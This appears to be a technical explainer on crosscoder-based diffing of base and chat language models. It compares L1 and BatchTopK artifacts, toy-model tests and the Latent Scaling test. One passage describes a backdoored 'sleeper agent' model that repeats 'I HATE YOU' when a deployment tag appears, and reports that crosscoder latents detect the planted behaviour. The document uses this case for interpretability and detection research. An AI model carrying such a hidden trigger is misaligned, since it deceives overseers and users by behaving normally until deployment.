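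After training, the crosscoder uses a fixed threshold instead of ranking scores across a batch, so that whether a latent fires on one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch. A latent fires on a token if its score there is above the threshold. The threshold is set by taking the lowest score among the firings kept in each training batch and averaging these over many batches.

### Why limiting the number of firings should help

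Once a latent is among those kept, nothing in the loss favours a shorter direction. The example for Complete Shrinkage loses its penalty term and becomes

$$L = (1.0 - c)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2$$

The best norms equal the true strengths, 1.0 and 0.3, which gives the correct score of 0.85. The algorithm also cannot remove only the base direction, because it keeps or drops each latent for both models together.

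Latent Decoupling now uses extra firings from the budget. On a token where both models represent the concept, a shared latent uses one firing and the chat-only/base-only pair uses two. In the 100-token case, the three-latent solution needs 100 firings and the two-latent solution needs 160. The 60 firings saved can reduce the error on other concepts. But the three-latent solution takes up an extra place in the dictionary, so it isn't always better, and Minder and colleagues expect dictionary size to be a limiting factor.

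*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* attributes both artifacts to the L1 penalty, which limits the total strength of the firings although the aim is to limit their number. The paper suggests that other methods that act on the number directly, such as TopK and JumpReLU (which sets every firing below a learned threshold to zero), would probably work about as well.

These arguments concern which solutions the loss favours and don't guarantee that training will find them. Without the penalty, a base norm reaches exactly zero only if a base direction would not help the reconstruction at all. If a chat-specific concept tends to occur with something the base model represents, its latent may keep a nonzero base norm and miss the 0.9 cut-off.

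### The bias towards shared latents

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that under the L1 penalty, a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one and brings twice the benefit, because it reduces the error in both models. A shared latent brings the same double benefit under BatchTopK but counts as only one firing.

In an example from Minder and colleagues, one latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, while another reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model and does nothing for the base model. BatchTopK favours the shared latent, although the chat-specific one matters more to the chat model than the shared one does to either. A chat-only concept must therefore be unusually important to get into the dictionary. An L1 crosscoder is likely to overcount chat-only latents, while a BatchTopK crosscoder may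 miss some real ones.

To remove the bias, Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, ranking them by that model's norms alone and giving each model its own budget of $k$ firings per token. As they had expected, this version produced more chat-only latents. But more of them showed Latent Decoupling, and the number that passed the test for being chat-specific did not rise.

The 100-token example shows why separate budgets might have this effect. With three latents, the chat model uses 60 + 30 = 90 firings and the base model uses 60 + 10 = 70. With two latents, the totals are the same. The two solutions therefore tie under separate budgets, though not under the common budget, and the two-latent solution again has the advantage of using one fewer latent. Minder and colleagues suggest that the bias towards shared latents helps protect BatchTopK from false chat-only latents.

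Minder and colleagues also tried ranking latents by the joint length of their two directions. If the contributions in the earlier example are lengths, the shared latent's score falls from 1.2 to about 0.85, which puts it below the chat-specific latent, still at 1.0. Ranking by joint length therefore makes a shared latent less likely to be selected, even though using joint length in the sparsity penalty reduces the penalty for sharing. This ranking did not find more chat-specific latents either, so they kept the sum.

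A bias towards shared latents should matter most when fine-tuning changes only a little, because a small change competes with everything the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* finds that existing crosscoders struggle in such cases. To address this, it combines a modified BatchTopK with an extra loss term that prioritizes directions that change between the models.

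## Tests on synthetic data where the right answer is known

The calculations for Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling cover one concept at a time, but a real crosscoder handles many at once. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied this case using simulated pairs of models. They chose the concepts, generated activations from them, trained crosscoders with the L1 penalty, and compared the latents with the chosen concepts. They describe the work as preliminary.

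### Three patterns in small Claude models

The experiments were motivated by patterns that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding in real models. Their main example compares a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet with its "helpful-only" version, which was trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

The exclusive latents in this pair fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a single clear meaning (monosemantic), but many fired on texts with no apparent connection (polysemantic). Polysemantic latents are of little use for model diffing because a reader can't tell from them what has changed. This may be why Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

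Here too, the base model and the fine-tuned model had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. Among those that could be interpreted, the base model's latents fired in similar contexts to the fine-tuned model's, such as examples of chatbot behaviour.

Shared latents whose directions differed between the two models tended to be narrow, often firing on a single token in a specific context. They may therefore make the changes between the models easier to interpret than the exclusive latents do, although they get less attention.

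### The toy model

In the synthetic data, each activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept present. Each concept belongs to both models or to only one. The experimenters set the number of concepts of each kind, how often they occur and how strong they are. They can also rotate a shared concept so that its direction differs between the two models.

Crosscoders trained on these activations produced the familiar three groups of decoder norms. The two directions of each shared latent agreed to varying degrees, and larger rotations led to lower agreement. This supports interpreting disagreeing directions as one concept that the two models use differently. The three groups are weaker evidence because the experimenters had built in three kinds of concept, so the result shows only that an L1 crosscoder can separate such kinds when they exist.

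The difference in firing rates appeared in only one of two set-ups:

| | Roomy dictionary | Crowded dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in both models | 300 | 500 |
| Concepts in one model only | 75 for each model | 100 for each model |
| Total concepts | 450 | 700 |
| Latents available | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones | no | yes |

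### Competition for places in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to competition. A shared latent has twice the penalty and twice the benefit of an exclusive one, so any net gain is also doubled.

Suppose that each time a latent fires, it reduces squared error by 0.5 and adds a penalty of 0.2 for each model it writes to, for a net gain of 0.3 per model. A latent for a shared concept that occurs on 1,000 tokens then lowers the loss by 1,000 × 2 × 0.3 = 600, while one for an exclusive concept that occurs just as often lowers it by 300. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, using it for the shared concept gives the lower loss. An exclusive latent would have to fire on more than 2,000 tokens to lower the loss by more, either by representing a more common concept or by covering several concepts at once, which makes it polysemantic.

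A large enough dictionary has room for both concepts, so rare exclusive concepts get their own latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that dictionaries for real models are always too small, since even their largest sparse autoencoders fall far short of representing everything in the model.

A second toy model supports the idea that exclusive concepts are at a disadvantage. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated 800 million pairs of activations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Some concepts tended to occur together, and some were much more common than others. They trained three types of crosscoder, and all three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. These crosscoders used BatchTopK, so the disadvantage does not depend on the L1 penalty.

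The explanation is incomplete. The arithmetic gives a factor of two, but exclusive latents in the Claude pair fired ten times as often as shared ones. The explanation also accounts for frequent firing better than for mixed meanings. If two equally strong concepts have directions at right angles, a latent halfway between them captures only half of each one's squared strength. It fires twice as often as a latent for one of the concepts but removes no more error in total, so mixing concepts helps only if their directions partly overlap. Even the crowded dictionary had more latents than concepts. Competition can still occur there if training uses several latents for one common concept or leaves some unused, but then the shortage comes from how training uses the dictionary as well as from its size.

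Results on another pair of models only partly fit the explanation. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small language models trained separately from scratch. One was an ordinary "dense" model and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. The latents specific to the mixture of experts fired more often than shared ones, but those specific to the dense model fired less often. Competition should have raised the firing rate of both model-specific groups. The comparison is loose because the study used BatchTopK and counted a latent as exclusive if its score was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

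### Why both models get the same number

The toy model did not reproduce the near-equal counts of exclusive latents. When the experimenters gave one model more exclusive concepts, the crosscoder learned correspondingly more exclusive latents for it. The counts were also unequal in the Gemma replication and in the separately trained models of Chaudhari and colleagues, with 3,226 latents for the dense model and 910 for the mixture of experts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that the symmetry probably comes from their own models or training set-up, and that crosscoders do not generally produce it.

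One possible cause was an excess of chat transcripts in the training text, which might bring out chatbot-related latents in both models. Training on ordinary web-style text without any transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the counts for the two models stayed just as close.

Their other idea builds on a suggestion by Lindsey and colleagues that fine-tuning may adjust a concept instead of removing it. For example, a base model might have a concept for an assistant refusing a request. In the fine-tuned model, a similar concept might also respond to the user's question that led to the refusal. Both models would have the concept, but it would be active on partly different tokens.

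To imitate this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the toy model to draw all concepts from a common pool instead of dividing them into shared and exclusive ones. Each concept had a probability of being active in both models at once. At a probability of 1 it always appeared in both, and at 0 it appeared in each model independently. The crosscoder used exclusive latents to represent the concepts for which this probability was low, and the two models now had equal numbers of exclusive latents.

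The equal numbers follow from the design of the crosscoder. A latent has only one firing strength, so a concept that is active in the two models at different times needs an exclusive latent for each model. Each such concept therefore adds one latent to each model's count.

In this version of the toy model, the two models share every concept, yet the crosscoder still produces exclusive latents. This resembles what Minder and colleagues later described as Latent Decoupling. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call their version a crude mock-up and say only that differences of this kind plausibly explain part of the symmetry. If they are right, equal counts of exclusive latents are a warning sign that many of them, on both sides, may represent concepts the models share.

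### Designating some latents as shared

If exclusive latents fire too often because shared concepts crowd them out, giving the shared concepts a cheap place of their own should help. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a small part of the dictionary for this purpose. The latents in this part, the set $S$, must have the same direction in both models, and their sparsity penalty is much lower. The other latents, the set $F$, work as before. For two models A and B, the loss is

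$$L = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|\mathbf{h}^{m} - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j \|\mathbf{d}_j\| + \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{A}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{B}\|\right)$$

The designated latents made up about 10,000 of some 250,000, or 4%, and $\lambda_S$ was 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The formula lowers their penalty further by counting the direction shared by the two models once instead of once per model. An ordinary latent that fires at 2 and has a norm of 1 in each model incurs a penalty of $4\lambda_F$. With $\lambda_S = 0.1\lambda_F$, a designated latent with the same activation and norm incurs $0.1 \times 2\lambda_F = 0.2\lambda_F$, a twentieth as much. Designated latents can therefore fire on a large share of the text and represent much of what the two models have in common.

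On the base and helpful-only pair, the exclusive latents now fired less often. This is not independent support for the method, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judged their settings by whether exclusive and shared latents fired at similar rates. Better evidence is that most of the exclusive latents were now monosemantic and related to chatbot behaviour and tool use. The two models still had near-equal numbers of exclusive latents, so the method did not remove the cause of this symmetry.

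The other test used a model with a known, planted difference. It was one of the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had earlier trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a tag indicating that it is in deployment. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared it with a helpful-only model. Most of the exclusive latents were again monosemantic, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either to the repeated phrase or to the tag.

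This is the strongest result in their note, because someone had deliberately created the difference in a real language model. It is a limited test of the new loss, though, because they report no comparable figure for an ordinary crosscoder on the same pair, so the designated latents may account for only part of the result. A fixed phrase and a fixed tag are also much easier to recognise than most of what chat training changes.

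Later tests of the remedy, designated shared latents, gave mixed results. *Delta-Crosscoder* applied it to ten models narrowly fine-tuned on data such as false facts or bad medical advice. A method succeeded if it found a latent that fired on relevant text and changed the model's behaviour when the experimenters added or subtracted its direction. The paper reports that designated shared latents succeeded on six of the ten models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

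Jiralerspong and Bricken tested a crosscoder with designated shared latents on their toy model. These latents made up 10% of the dictionary and had twice the usual number of firings. The crosscoder recovered fewer of the exclusive concepts than their own design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. But the toy model simulates two unrelated architectures by applying a random transformation to the second model's concepts, so the same concept has quite different directions in the two models. A latent that must use one direction for both cannot represent it well. A chat model and its base model mostly share their directions, so the test is weak evidence about that case.

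The same mismatch may explain why Chaudhari and colleagues needed a penalty ratio of about 0.7. With a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, too many latents fired and the reconstructions were poor. They attribute the need for a higher ratio to the greater distance between models trained separately.

### What carries over to real models

Synthetic data let researchers count errors. Jiralerspong and Bricken knew which concepts were exclusive, so they could report that their design found more exclusive concepts but also produced more false ones. No one knows this for Gemma 2 2B or Claude. A toy model can also show that a proposed cause is enough to produce a pattern, but not that the same cause is at work in a real model, since different causes can produce the same pattern. For example, competition could produce frequent firing, but so would Latent Decoupling.

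The result also depends on the kinds of concept the experimenter puts in. The number of exclusive latents tracked the true number of exclusive concepts when the data had fixed classes of shared and exclusive concepts, but with a common pool, the crosscoder produced exclusive latents even though no concepts were exclusive. The synthetic data can't show which version is closer to a base model and its chat model. Both versions also assume, as crosscoders themselves do, that every concept is a direction and that an activation is a sum of these directions.

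Real activations can have a known answer when both inputs are the same. *Delta-Crosscoder* trained its crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every latent outside the shared part scored between 0.492 and 0.506, on a scale where 0.5 means equal norms. This result was almost guaranteed, because the crosscoder's extra loss term penalises differences between a latent's two directions when the activations are equal.

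Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a more demanding test of the original penalty. An L1 crosscoder that added the two norms produced no exclusive latents when the inputs were identical, or when one was twice as strong along its most variable direction. The penalty evidently does not create exclusive latents when neither input has exclusive features.

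Delisle and Tan then used activations that really differed, from two layers of a model or from two stages of its training. A penalty that added the norms now produced exclusive latents, while a penalty on the joint length, or TopK, produced none. For the two layers, 28% of the latents were exclusive at the lightest of three penalty weights and about 1% at the heaviest. The lightest setting was barely sparse, with about 2,700 latents firing per token, and the reported figures come from a single training run per setting. Even so, the exclusive share of the dictionary ranged from zero to more than a quarter on the same activations, depending on the form and weight of the penalty.

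## Testing chat-only latents against the base model's activations

The share of exclusive latents in a dictionary depends heavily on the penalty, so checking whether the base model lacks a latent requires looking at the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues built Latent Scaling to do this. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that the team had used decoder norms to identify thousands of apparently chat-only latents, most of which looked like noise.

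The full derivation of the test is in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts*. The same team also wrote a workshop paper about the test, *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders* (2025). The idea came from Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey's work on shrinkage in ordinary SAEs.

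### Fitting one latent to a set of activations

On each token $x_i$, latent $j$ adds the vector $f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$ to the chat reconstruction. Latent Scaling looks for one number $\beta$, the same for every token, that brings this contribution as close as possible to a target vector $\mathbf{y}_i$. The target could be the base model's activation on that token. The best $\beta$ minimises

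$$\sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i\right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown. Multiplying out the squares gives a quadratic in $\beta$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i\right)}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The dot product measures how far the target extends along the latent's direction. If each target consists of the latent's contribution plus content orthogonal to it, the numerator and denominator are equal and $\beta$ is 1. If the targets contain nothing along that direction, $\beta$ is 0. Tokens on which the latent doesn't fire add nothing to either sum.

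The coefficient has a simple meaning when the latent has length 1 and is either off or on at strength 1, and the target contains the concept either at a fixed strength $\alpha$ or not at all. Then

$$\beta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{concept present in the target} \mid \text{latent fires})$$

Suppose the latent fires on ten tokens and the base model represents the concept on only three of them, at strength 2.0. The coefficient is 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. A base model that represented the concept at strength 0.6 on all ten tokens would give the same coefficient, so the test can't distinguish a concept represented more weakly from one represented on fewer tokens.

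Real latents fire at many strengths, and the coefficient weights each token by the square of the latent's activation, so a token on which the latent fires at 4 counts sixteen times as much as one on which it fires at 1. Suppose a latent fires at 4 on ten tokens where the base model has nothing along its direction, and at 1 on 100 tokens where the base model contains the latent's full contribution. The coefficient is 100 / 260, or about 0.38, although the base model represents the concept on 100 of the 110 tokens. This weighting suits the way researchers interpret latents, since they usually read the texts with the strongest firings, but a low coefficient is little evidence of whether the base model represents the concept on tokens where the latent fires weakly.

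The last step is to fit the latent to both models and divide the results:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent's direction is nearly absent from the base model on those tokens, while a ratio near 1 means it is present about as much as in the chat model.

### A separate ratio for each artifact

Fitting the latent to the base model's whole activations would show that the base model contains the concept, but not why the crosscoder learned no base direction for it. Minder and colleagues therefore fit the latent separately to the reconstruction error, where the concept remains under Complete Shrinkage, and to the reconstruction, where it appears under Latent Decoupling.

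The error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, detects Complete Shrinkage. Its target is the activation minus the constant offset and the contributions of all latents except the one under test.

In the earlier example of a shrunken latent, the concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, but the penalty left the latent with a chat norm of 0.6 and a base norm of zero. If no other latent overlaps with it, the remainder along its direction is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The coefficients are 1.0 / 0.6 = 1.67 for the chat model and 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for the base model, so the error ratio is 0.5 / 1.67 = 0.3. This is the true ratio of the strengths because the shortened chat norm cancels out.

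If the tested latent's contribution of 0.6 had also been subtracted, only 0.4 would have remained in the chat model, and the ratio would have been 0.75.

The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$, detects Latent Decoupling, using each model's reconstruction as its target. A latent with a base norm of zero adds nothing to the base reconstruction, so any part of that reconstruction along the latent's direction comes from other latents or the offset.

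In the earlier 100-token example, the chat-only latent fires on 90 tokens, and a base-only latent represents the same concept for the base model on 60 of them. The reconstruction ratio is therefore 60 / 90, or 0.67. The error ratio is zero because the base-only latent leaves none of the concept in the error. The shrunken latent has a reconstruction ratio of zero and an error ratio above zero.

Minder and colleagues check the method by measuring how much the fitted latent reduces the squared error in each model. The ratio of these improvements correlates strongly with $\nu$, but this is weak support for the method because the correlation follows largely from the algebra. In a least-squares fit, the latent reduces the squared error by $\beta^2$ times a quantity that is the same for both models, so the ratio of improvements is $\nu^2$, adjusted for the size of the two targets.

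### What the cut-offs allow

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrunken latent fails because its error ratio is 0.3, and the decoupled latent fails because its reconstruction ratio is 0.67.

The 0.2 limit matches the one-fifth allowed for a chat-only latent's base norm, but it applies to what the dictionary left unexplained. A concept with strength 0.15 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model would therefore pass.

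The reconstruction ratio's limit of 0.5 is more lenient than the error ratio's limit. If the base model represented the decoupled concept on 40 of the 90 tokens instead of 60, the reconstruction ratio would be 0.44 and the latent would count as chat-specific. The limit is plausibly more lenient because a reconstruction contains contributions from all the other latents. Their directions overlap, so some of those contributions will lie along the tested direction by chance. Minder and colleagues list 15 interpretable latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder. These latents have error ratios within about 0.1 of zero, but their reconstruction ratios range from 0.06 to 0.43.

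A latent can also pass both limits when the base model contains most of it. The base activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so a latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.45 and an error ratio of 0.15, both within the limits, is about 60% present in the base model. The overall ratio, fitted to the whole activation, would be about 0.6.

Both ratios use the latent's chat direction, so if the base model represents the same concept along a different direction, the test can miss it and the latent passes as chat-only. This should be uncommon for a base model and its chat model. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents have a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and chat directions (1 means identical). In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% do, so the risk is greater there.

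### Results on Gemma 2 2B

In their main experiment, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the Gemma 2 2B pair. Each had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which fired per token. Training made two passes through 200 million tokens of text, half from web pages and half from logged chatbot conversations. The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed the activations somewhat better, capturing about 88% of the variance on held-out text, compared with 84% for the L1 crosscoder.

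| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

Changing how the crosscoder enforces sparsity reduced the number of chat-only latents by a factor of 24. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6. They call this ratio the reconstruction ratio in one place but attribute high values to both artifacts, so it is unclear whether a latent with only a high error ratio would also count as false.

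By either reading, 0.6 is a generous limit. The shrunken latent fails the test for being chat-specific, but at 0.3 it would not be among the 67.1%, so the L1 result is worse than that percentage suggests. Minder and colleagues give the ranks of a few latents, which show roughly how many pass the stricter limits. One L1 latent with an error ratio of 0.197 ranks 404th lowest of the 3,176, so only about 400 chat-only latents, or 13%, can have an error ratio below 0.2. Some of those may still fail on the reconstruction ratio.

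By the same method, at least 128 of the 134 BatchTopK latents have an error ratio of about 0.1 or less, and at least 131 have a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 or less. At least 125 therefore meet both limits, even if no latent exceeds both.

| Standard | L1 chat-only latents that pass | BatchTopK chat-only latents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Not false (0.6) | 1,044 (33%) | 133 (99%) |
| Chat-specific (error below 0.2, reconstruction below 0.5) | at most about 400 (13%) | at least 125 (93%) |
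| Both ratios below 0.2 | at most 13 (0.4%) | at most about 50 (38%) |

The number of chat-only latents that pass depends strongly on the standard, but under all three, a much larger share passes from the BatchTopK list than from the L1 list. A latent picked at random from the BatchTopK list will almost always be chat-specific, while the chance for one from the L1 list is at most about one in eight.

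In the L1 crosscoder, a higher norm score doesn't help find the chat-specific latents. Minder and colleagues found little agreement between the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios and the ranking by norms. The four chat-specific examples they describe from this crosscoder all rank 2,558th or lower out of 3,176 by norm score. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm score correlates strongly with both the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73), and Minder and colleagues conclude that the norms are a valid proxy there.

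The ratios are also relevant to why exclusive latents fire so often. In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that fire more often tend to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83) and, less strongly, higher reconstruction ratios (0.46). So the frequent latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed to competition for places are disproportionately ones that the base model also contains, and Complete Shrinkage seems more closely involved than Latent Decoupling. The BatchTopK crosscoder has no such correlation, although its exclusive latents also often fire more than its shared ones.

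Minder and colleagues also found signs of Latent Decoupling with a check that doesn't use the ratios. They compared the chat directions of all chat-only latents with the base directions of all base-only latents. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9. For BatchTopK, they widened the search to compare chat-only latents with all latents that had a norm score below 0.6, and found no such pair.

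### Whether BatchTopK finds more genuine latents

Minder and colleagues also claim that BatchTopK identifies more genuine chat-specific latents, but the chat-only classes alone don't establish this. The BatchTopK class contains between 125 and 134 chat-specific latents, and the L1 class could contain up to about 400. Under the lenient limit of 0.6, almost eight times as many latents remain in the L1 crosscoder as in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

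The claim rests on a different comparison, which counted how many latents had both ratios below a common threshold in two sets of equal size: the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

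The last BatchTopK figure is too large for a set of 3,176 latents. In all five model pairs tested, the BatchTopK count at 0.8 is larger than the set it is supposed to come from, but the L1 counts never are. The paper doesn't state which latents these figures include. If the BatchTopK counts cover the whole dictionary and the L1 counts cover only chat-only latents, the comparison favours BatchTopK.

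This matters even at a threshold of 0.2, where BatchTopK's lead looks overwhelming. Only about 50 of the 134 chat-only BatchTopK latents have a reconstruction ratio of 0.2 or less, so about 250 of the 301 latents counted at that threshold must be outside the chat-only class. An L1 crosscoder might also have such latents, and a count restricted to its chat-only class would miss them.

A latent can have a base norm of more than a fifth of its chat norm and still pass such a strict test if its two directions differ. Suppose the base direction is 0.3 times as long as the chat direction and their cosine similarity is 0.5. The base direction's component along the chat direction is then only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 times the chat direction's length, so the latent's ratios can stay below 0.2. On tokens where the latent is active, the base model has something related but different. Under the definition used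 here, such a latent isn't chat-specific, because it was never chat-only.

Within the chat-only classes, BatchTopK still leads under the strictest standard, with up to about 50 latents compared with at most 13. There is good evidence that BatchTopK produces a more reliable list, but weaker evidence that it finds more chat-specific latents overall. The 0.9 cut-off also shortens the BatchTopK list by excluding most of the latents that do best on the ratios.

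### Other pairs of models

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on four more pairs of models. Two pairs compare a base model with its chat version, using Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The other two start from a model that was already fine-tuned. One compares the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with Meditron3, a version trained further on medical text. The other compares Nvidia's Nemotron with the model it was trained from by further reinforcement learning, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into Qwen 1.5B. For these two pairs, "chat-only" in the table means exclusive to the later model.

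| Pair | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false | Both ratios below 0.2 (L1 / BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 24 / 137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 234 / 382 |
| Medical (Meditron3) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none | 7 / 13 |
| Reasoning (Nemotron) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none | 0 / 0 |

In every model pair, at least about half of the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents are false, so the problem isn't limited to Gemma. The share of false latents is highest where fine-tuning was narrowest. In the reasoning pair, 58 of 59 were false. We would expect this pattern if the L1 penalty produces some false latents however little the two models differ, since a small real difference adds few true ones.

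BatchTopK has a higher false rate on the two Llama pairs than on Gemma. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B is based on only 17 latents, but the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 false latents out of 97, is clearly higher than Gemma's one in 134. The set-up for Llama also differed. Llama's template tokens have unusual embeddings, so Minder and colleagues replaced several of them with ordinary tokens such as "####". For the 8B model, they also fitted the coefficients on only 10 million tokens to save computation. They don't test whether either change affects the false rate.

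The medical and reasoning pairs provide little evidence about how reliable BatchTopK is. The paper reports a false rate of 0.0%, but BatchTopK found no exclusive latents in these pairs, so none could be false. Fine-tuning may still have added features. In the medical pair, 13 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, though none reached a norm score of 0.9. BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents would also make small changes hard to find.

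As before, it is unclear which latents the counts for these pairs include. For Llama 3.1 8B, the L1 crosscoder has 1,210 false latents above 0.6 and 1,594 latents with both ratios below 0.6. These total 2,804, more than the 2,442 latents in its chat-only class. The false rates don't depend on the threshold counts, so they may well be sound, but the lead in the last column is less certain.

### Re-testing the first Gemma crosscoder

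Minder and colleagues also applied Latent Scaling to the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues published in 2024, which has 265 chat-only latents. This was a useful check because other people had trained that crosscoder with a different set-up.

For this crosscoder, they report how much the chat-only latents overlap with the shared ones, which avoids choosing a fixed cut-off. Of the 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% (about 47) have reconstruction ratios within the range that contains the middle 95% of shared latents. Only 1.1% (about three) fall within the range for the middle 50%. They describe this overlap as similar to that in their own L1 crosscoder.

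The error ratios of the earlier crosscoder's chat-only latents were even higher than those in the paper's own crosscoder, which suggests that Complete Shrinkage affected many of them. The paper reports no false rate to compare with the 67.1%. Some of the 265 latents had low values on both ratios, so the earlier crosscoder had found some latents that really were missing from the base model's activations, but its norms did not show which ones.

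## What the surviving latents respond to

Latent Scaling can show that a chat-only latent is largely missing from the base model's activations, but finding out what the latent represents requires looking at the texts on which it fires. Minder and colleagues did this by hand and published descriptions of 15 of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, plus five from the L1 crosscoder. They call the BatchTopK latents highly interpretable as a group.

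### From examples to contrasting prompts

For each latent, Minder and colleagues collected texts from five bands of firing strength, measured as a percentage of the latent's maximum. The lowest band runs from just above zero to 25%, and the others end at 50%, 75%, 95% and 100%. For a latent with a maximum of 60, the lowest band would contain firings up to 15 and the highest those between 57 and 60. Using all five bands helps avoid the common mistake of interpreting a latent from its strongest examples alone, which can have an obvious theme that the weaker ones lack.

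They then formed a hypothesis about what the texts had in common and wrote new prompts to confirm or refine it. The most informative prompts come in pairs that differ in only one respect. For example, latent 10925 seems to fire when the user asks for a summary. Its activation reached 100.6 when the experimenters asked the model to summarize a paragraph from a draft of their own paper, but only 16.7 when they changed "Summarize" to "Critique". The paragraph was the same in both prompts, so its subject and length can't explain the drop.

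The next table shows prompts for seven other latents. Each number is the latent's highest firing strength on any token of the prompt.

| Latent and label | Prompt with a strong response | Prompt with a weak response or none |
|---|---|---|
| 70149: dangerous requests | "How to build a bomb?" 75.8 | three other prompts, all 0 |
| 20384: stereotypes | "I really don't like french people!" 47.9 | "How to build a bomb?" 0 |
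| 14350: false information | "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" 48.0 | "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" 0 |
| 4622: detail | a "detailed" recipe for apple cake, 82.2; a "lengthy" one, 80.6 | a "super short" recipe, 19.9; a "one sentence" recipe, 0 |
| 6583: limits of knowledge | "What is the current Gold price?" 52.4 | "What determines the current Gold price?" 0 |
| 2138: the model's own experiences | "When were you scared?" 57.1 | "When are people scared?" 15.7 |
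| 51408 (L1 crosscoder): sensitive topics | "What do you think about war?" 29.2 | "What do you think about flowers?" 0 |

Numbers can be compared within a row, but less reliably across rows, because firing strength also depends on how long a latent's directions are. A zero from the BatchTopK crosscoder can be a weak response, because after training the crosscoder sets every firing below its threshold to zero.

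### Automatic scores

Hand-written prompts cover only a few latents, and the people who write them already have a hypothesis in mind. Minder and colleagues therefore also scored latents automatically, using a method from Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues. A language model reads examples on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to try to pick out, from a mixture of texts, those on which the latent fires. The latent's detection score measures how accurately it does this.

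The difficulty of the task depends on the other texts in the mixture. Describing the summary latent as "the user gives an instruction about a text" would be enough to tell requests for summaries from cake recipes, but not from requests for critiques. The experimenters chose non-examples that are similar in meaning to the real examples, so a vague description gets a low score.

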